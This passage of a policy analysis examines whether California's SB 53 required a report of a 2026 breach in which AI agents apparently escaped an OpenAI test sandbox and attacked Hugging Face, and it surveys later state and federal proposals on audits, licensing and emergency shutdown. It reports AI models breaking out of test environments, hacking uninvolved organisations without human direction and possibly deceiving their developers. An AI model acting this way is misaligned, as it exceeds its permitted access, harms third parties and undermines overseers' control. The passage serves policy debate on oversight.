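The act's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out the deception itself, and Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's report that the act expressly excludes this sort of test therefore overstates the exception. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe. A lawyer could answer that the models did, on a small scale and without human direction, one of the things the act lists as a route to catastrophe.

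OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, but the text did not require it. The state's public discussion did not address the difficult part. Snow did not analyze the four categories at the hearing. Bauer-Kahan and the California Assembly's background paper described the reporting threshold in terms of death, injury or $1 billion in damage, but left out deception, the only category that requires no physical or financial harm. The investigators' findings about the logs, which came out more than two weeks after Snow spoke, make the case for a report stronger than it looked at the time.

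The July 2025 text of the bill would probably have covered the breach. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, a loss of control would have counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face's costs of responding to the attack would arguably have been enough. Deception would have counted without proof that it increased catastrophic risk, the condition that Arnold and Llerena found hardest to satisfy. OpenAI might still have disputed the meaning of "loss of control", as Lindsay did when he told lawmakers that the phrase had both technical and legal meanings.

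A legal duty to report might not have made OpenAI disclose its role any sooner. Under either text, it would have had 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and it disclosed its role eight days after the attack ended. But OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May, and if that activity included deception, the July text might have required the company to report it before the attack on Hugging Face.

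Any report would also have been brief. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena want to know much more, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably help the state more than the required reports.

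Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the breach, according to Mission Local. He could seek a fine under SB 53 by arguing that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, which must cover risks from internal use. He would not need to prove that the breach was a critical safety incident, but he would face the same problem of interpreting the company's own words.

### Who can warn the state?

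An employee who saw the warning signs could, in principle, have reported them to the Attorney General before the attack. But critics had argued since 2025 that the act protects too few people for such reporting to work well. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

The act's special whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on incident risk. An engineer who maintains the test servers might notice a misbehaving agent before the safety team does and still not be covered. The act explicitly preserves other employees' right to report a breach of SB 53 under the general whistleblower law. But as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises it, the general law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law,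 while the special protection also covers warnings of a serious danger that breaks no law. This difference matters because the act lets companies decide so much of their own conduct.

Outsiders also lost a proposed protection. The July 2025 bill would have barred developers from stopping firms that helped them manage catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from taking information to the Attorney General. Outside evaluators can learn a lot about a company's models, but they often depend on the company for access. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had handled the incident. Mission Local reports that OpenAI also limited them to an 18-day period that began on 26 June. The deleted clause would not have widened their access, but a similar rule could protect evaluators who tell the state what they see.

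The Attorney General's annual report will cover only warnings made under the special protection. If it shows very few, readers won't be able to tell whether employees had little to report or those with something to report were outside the protected group.

### Failure or first step?

On the least favourable view, SB 53 failed when California first needed it. Snow acknowledged that the state had learned of the summer's incidents through voluntary disclosure, not through a reporting duty. The victim of the July breach was the first company to disclose it. Voluntary disclosure was also incomplete. According to Mission Local, Reuters later tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

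The more favourable view is that a first law will have mistakes, and that the breach exposed an important one. Snow said that OES was reviewing the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Working Group's warning that trivial reports could bury serious ones was also a reason to start with a narrow definition. OES likewise told Mission Local that the act was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

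That argument supports a narrow definition, but it gives less support to this one, because a report of a frontier model attacking an uninvolved company with no human directing it is hardly trivial. Arnold and Llerena also object that the act requires companies to establish deception and increased risk before they report, when officials may need the report to find out whether either occurred. They would require short reports on a wider range of unexpected events and safety failures, and keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so all three states have this gap.

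Events over the summer gave some support to the theory behind SB 53. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told lawmakers that, after OpenAI's disclosure, her company reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. One company's disclosure had helped another find a similar problem, one of the benefits the Working Group expected from incident reporting. But Anthropic could act on the news because OpenAI had made it public. If OpenAI had filed only a confidential report with OES, Anthropic would have had no right to read it.

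California now has better evidence about where the threshold should be, but SB 53 did not produce it. Officials cannot rely on learning of the next mistake in the same way, because if a reporting threshold is too high, companies may keep private the events that would show it.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" that will inform later policy, and say further policy should follow. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also argue that the act's approach lets government bodies verify what companies tell them. This description fits the Working Group's recommendations better than the signed act, which requires no independent audit.

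Several of the assessment's authors have a stake in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the Working Group and now works at Anthropic, though he did his part of the assessment while at Carnegie. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also helped write the Working Group's report, and Michael Chen now works at OES. They know the policy unusually well, but they are partly judging their own design.

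The act's update procedure will not fix the threshold for a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology must advise each year on which models and developers the act covers, but it does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which only the Legislature can change.

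## Have heavier rules followed?

By early December 2026, California had passed two laws on AI auditors to go with SB 53. Neither makes developers liable for harm or requires them to get permission before releasing a model. Lawmakers were considering much stricter rules in Sacramento and in Congress, where one proposal would create liability and another licensing.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

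On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had lobbied against the bill in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

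OpenAI wanted the act to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The July breach would fit this description even without any injury or proof of deception, but an agent that took over a website without reaching anything confidential might not. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These would be technical duties, which SB 53 mostly avoids. OpenAI did not ask for liability or licensing.

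Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might be needed anyway. This objection has limited force while SB 53's main duties apply only to the largest developers, but it would matter more if California extended them to all developers.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and in November the state was still only recommending wider incident reporting.

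Wiener thinks California should already have had stricter rules. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach and that events had proved its critics wrong. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued more narrowly that the bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still thought federal regulation was better.

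Calvin's argument is easier to defend than a claim that SB 1047 would have stopped the attack. The bill's shutdown requirement would have helped only if the developer knew something was wrong, and OpenAI found out too late. An auditor who examined the test environment might have found the weakness in advance. Wiener had a stake in the comparison, since he wrote the vetoed bill and was running for Congress at the time.

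### Two laws for auditors

The new California laws are SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, explains why they deal with auditors first. Several California bills had tried to require independent audits of AI, but none had become law with the requirement intact. Trade associations had complained that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and what auditors should check.

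The July version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for checking whether a system complied with state law, and advanced standards for checking whether it went well beyond that. The state would have designated the most capable auditors as independent verification organisations. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every field that uses AI. Encode worried about who would choose the commissioners, and McNerney agreed to give the Legislature two of the appointments.

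Under the signed law, the state must set its criteria for these organisations by 1 May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI to register and meet standards for independence and reporting. But neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 gives victims no new right to sue, but it may change how the two sides argue a lawsuit. Moses reports that an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company over harm. A developer could therefore use a good audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, but a court could still find it negligent. A bad audit could help the victim, although a company that expects one can avoid being audited. Under the July text, failing to meet one of the commission's standards would not by itself create liability.

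An early version of SB 813, from 2025, was much more favourable to developers and would have given those with certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. That would have reversed the argument for disclosure first, since a company could have used disclosure to escape liability it might already face under ordinary law.

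In 2025 a critic in Tech Policy Press predicted that the Working Group report would stall liability bills in California until at least 2026, because it didn't address liability in any depth. The modest wording in SB 813 fits that prediction. But the report may not have caused the delay, since Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, which included penalties for harm, before the group started work.

### New York and Illinois

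New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, describes the two laws as similarly light. RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than SB 53's usual 15 days, but has no whistleblower protections. An early version of RAISE required outside evaluation of models, but that requirement was dropped, as it was in California.

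Illinois restored the audit requirement. Its SB 315 largely copies SB 53 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, but it also makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, state officials can read their reports, and developers must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Illinois therefore took a step beyond disclosure, towards independent verification, before the summer's incidents. But the auditors check compliance with a law that still lets developers write most of their own safety rules.

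### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, directing state agencies to speed up work on the two auditor laws and to develop recommendations on mandatory verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a response to alarm over rogue AI incidents and as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed.

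The Government Operations Agency's recommendations followed on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need reliable ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

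Newsom's announcement proposes neither a liability rule nor licensing, although compulsory testing would come close to licensing if a developer had to pass the tests before releasing a model. The power to cap self-improvement is in one way stricter than licensing, because the state could limit a whole line of research.

The recommendations also apply baseline standards to every AI company, whereas SB 53's supporters defended it in 2025 as a law aimed at a few large developers. A rule for all companies would cover a small firm with a dangerous model, which answers one of the trade associations' objections to SB 53. But it would impose costs on companies whose models pose little catastrophic risk, unless the standards varied with the danger.

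Most of this would require new laws. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027. State lawmakers then introduced several bills on 7 December. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the bills would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and ensure that companies have emergency shutdown plans. As Moses points out, a California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of the Legislature vote to make it urgent, so ordinary bills passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028.

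| California measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it adds | Liability or licensing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813 | Law | Standards and state-approved auditors, for voluntary use | An audit can be evidence in a lawsuit |
| AB 1405 | Law, with a registry from 2029 | Compulsory registration of AI auditors | Neither |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, for state agencies | Faster work on the auditor laws, and a request for recommendations | Neither |
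| November recommendations | Advice | State-set standards, compulsory testing, emergency shutdown, caps on self-improvement | Neither, in the governor's summary |
| December package | Bills | A moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, shutdown plans | Neither, in KTVU's summary |

### Liability and licensing in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were under consideration on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Only two go directly to the measures that SB 53 left out.

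The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two House Democrats and one Republican, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face breach fits that description well. Unlike Anthropic's 2024 proposal, the rule would not clearly apply if someone deliberately used a model to help make a weapon.

Besides adding liability, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast their capabilities grew. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI development.

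Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the evaluations. The third proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would also rely on independent evaluators but would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three had become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared a House committee earlier in the year, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

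How a federal law treats state laws may matter as much for SB 53 as the federal law's safety rules. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funds for states with laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws, according to CSIS. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July, would have replaced state frontier laws with uniform national rules. States could then no longer have used what they learned from disclosure to write stricter laws.

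By December the politics had changed. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The executive branch could still challenge California in court, and Moses expects the federal government to oppose any binding state standard.

### What Anthropic and Encode now want

Anthropic no longer argues that disclosure is enough. In the June 2026 essay that called transparency laws insufficient, Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft. In passages quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he argued that outside experts should have to test the models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high standards. This is close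 to licensing, which Anthropic had not asked for when it endorsed SB 53.

The company's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, was much more cautious. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage as SB 53. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the bill would override SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws.

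The draft was much weaker than Amodei's comparison suggested, because an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft without asking a judge. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it. The main provisions Hashim describes do not include liability, which Anthropic had called the core of its 2024 proposal.

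Encode has moved more consistently towards binding rules. In September it signed a letter to Senate leaders with the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others (ARI, 2026). They asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states go further. They wrote that transparency would keep falling short without binding standards. They did not ask for liability or licensing, although they called their requests a minimum.

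Calvin said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". Among other things, he objected that it directed courts to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. Encode and Anthropic had backed the same disclosure law in 2025. A year later they agreed that outsiders should check developers' claims, but differed over how easily a government should be able to act on the results.

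### What changed lawmakers' minds?

California adopted disclosure in 2025 and planned much stricter rules in 2026. That timing doesn't by itself show that the sequencing argument worked, because almost none of the evidence that officials cited came from SB 53. In his November announcement, Newsom pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The best-known cases had come to light without the act's reporting duty.

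Federal lawmakers gave similar reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs cites models that broke out of tests and hacked other companies. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) refers to rogue agents and warnings from experts and industry executives. The September letter to the Senate adds accounts from whistleblowers but does not indicate whether SB 53's protections helped any of them come forward.

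The Government Operations Agency consulted OES on its recommendations, so developers' confidential filings with OES may have influenced them. Nothing in the announcement indicates that they did.

The incidents do not explain everything either. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Illinois had passed its audit requirement by late May, Amodei had called for binding rules in June, and California's Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7. Anthropic's Mythos model had also worried the White House in April because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The administration then briefly considered requiring government review before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS.

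The change over the summer is clearer for emergency shutdown requirements. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June, found that the idea had lost support and that none of the newer state bills it examined included it. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announces a bill, introduced on 23 July, that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. The bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach, though its two sponsors had probably started drafting it earlier. By November Newsom, who had vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, was recommending one, along with state power to use it.

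SB 53's text had more influence than the evidence the act produced. Illinois added audits to the act's framework, Anthropic borrowed the act's thresholds for catastrophe, and OpenAI proposed amendments to the act's reporting duty. Lawmakers also had a specific failure to correct, because everyone could see that a serious breach had not triggered a report.
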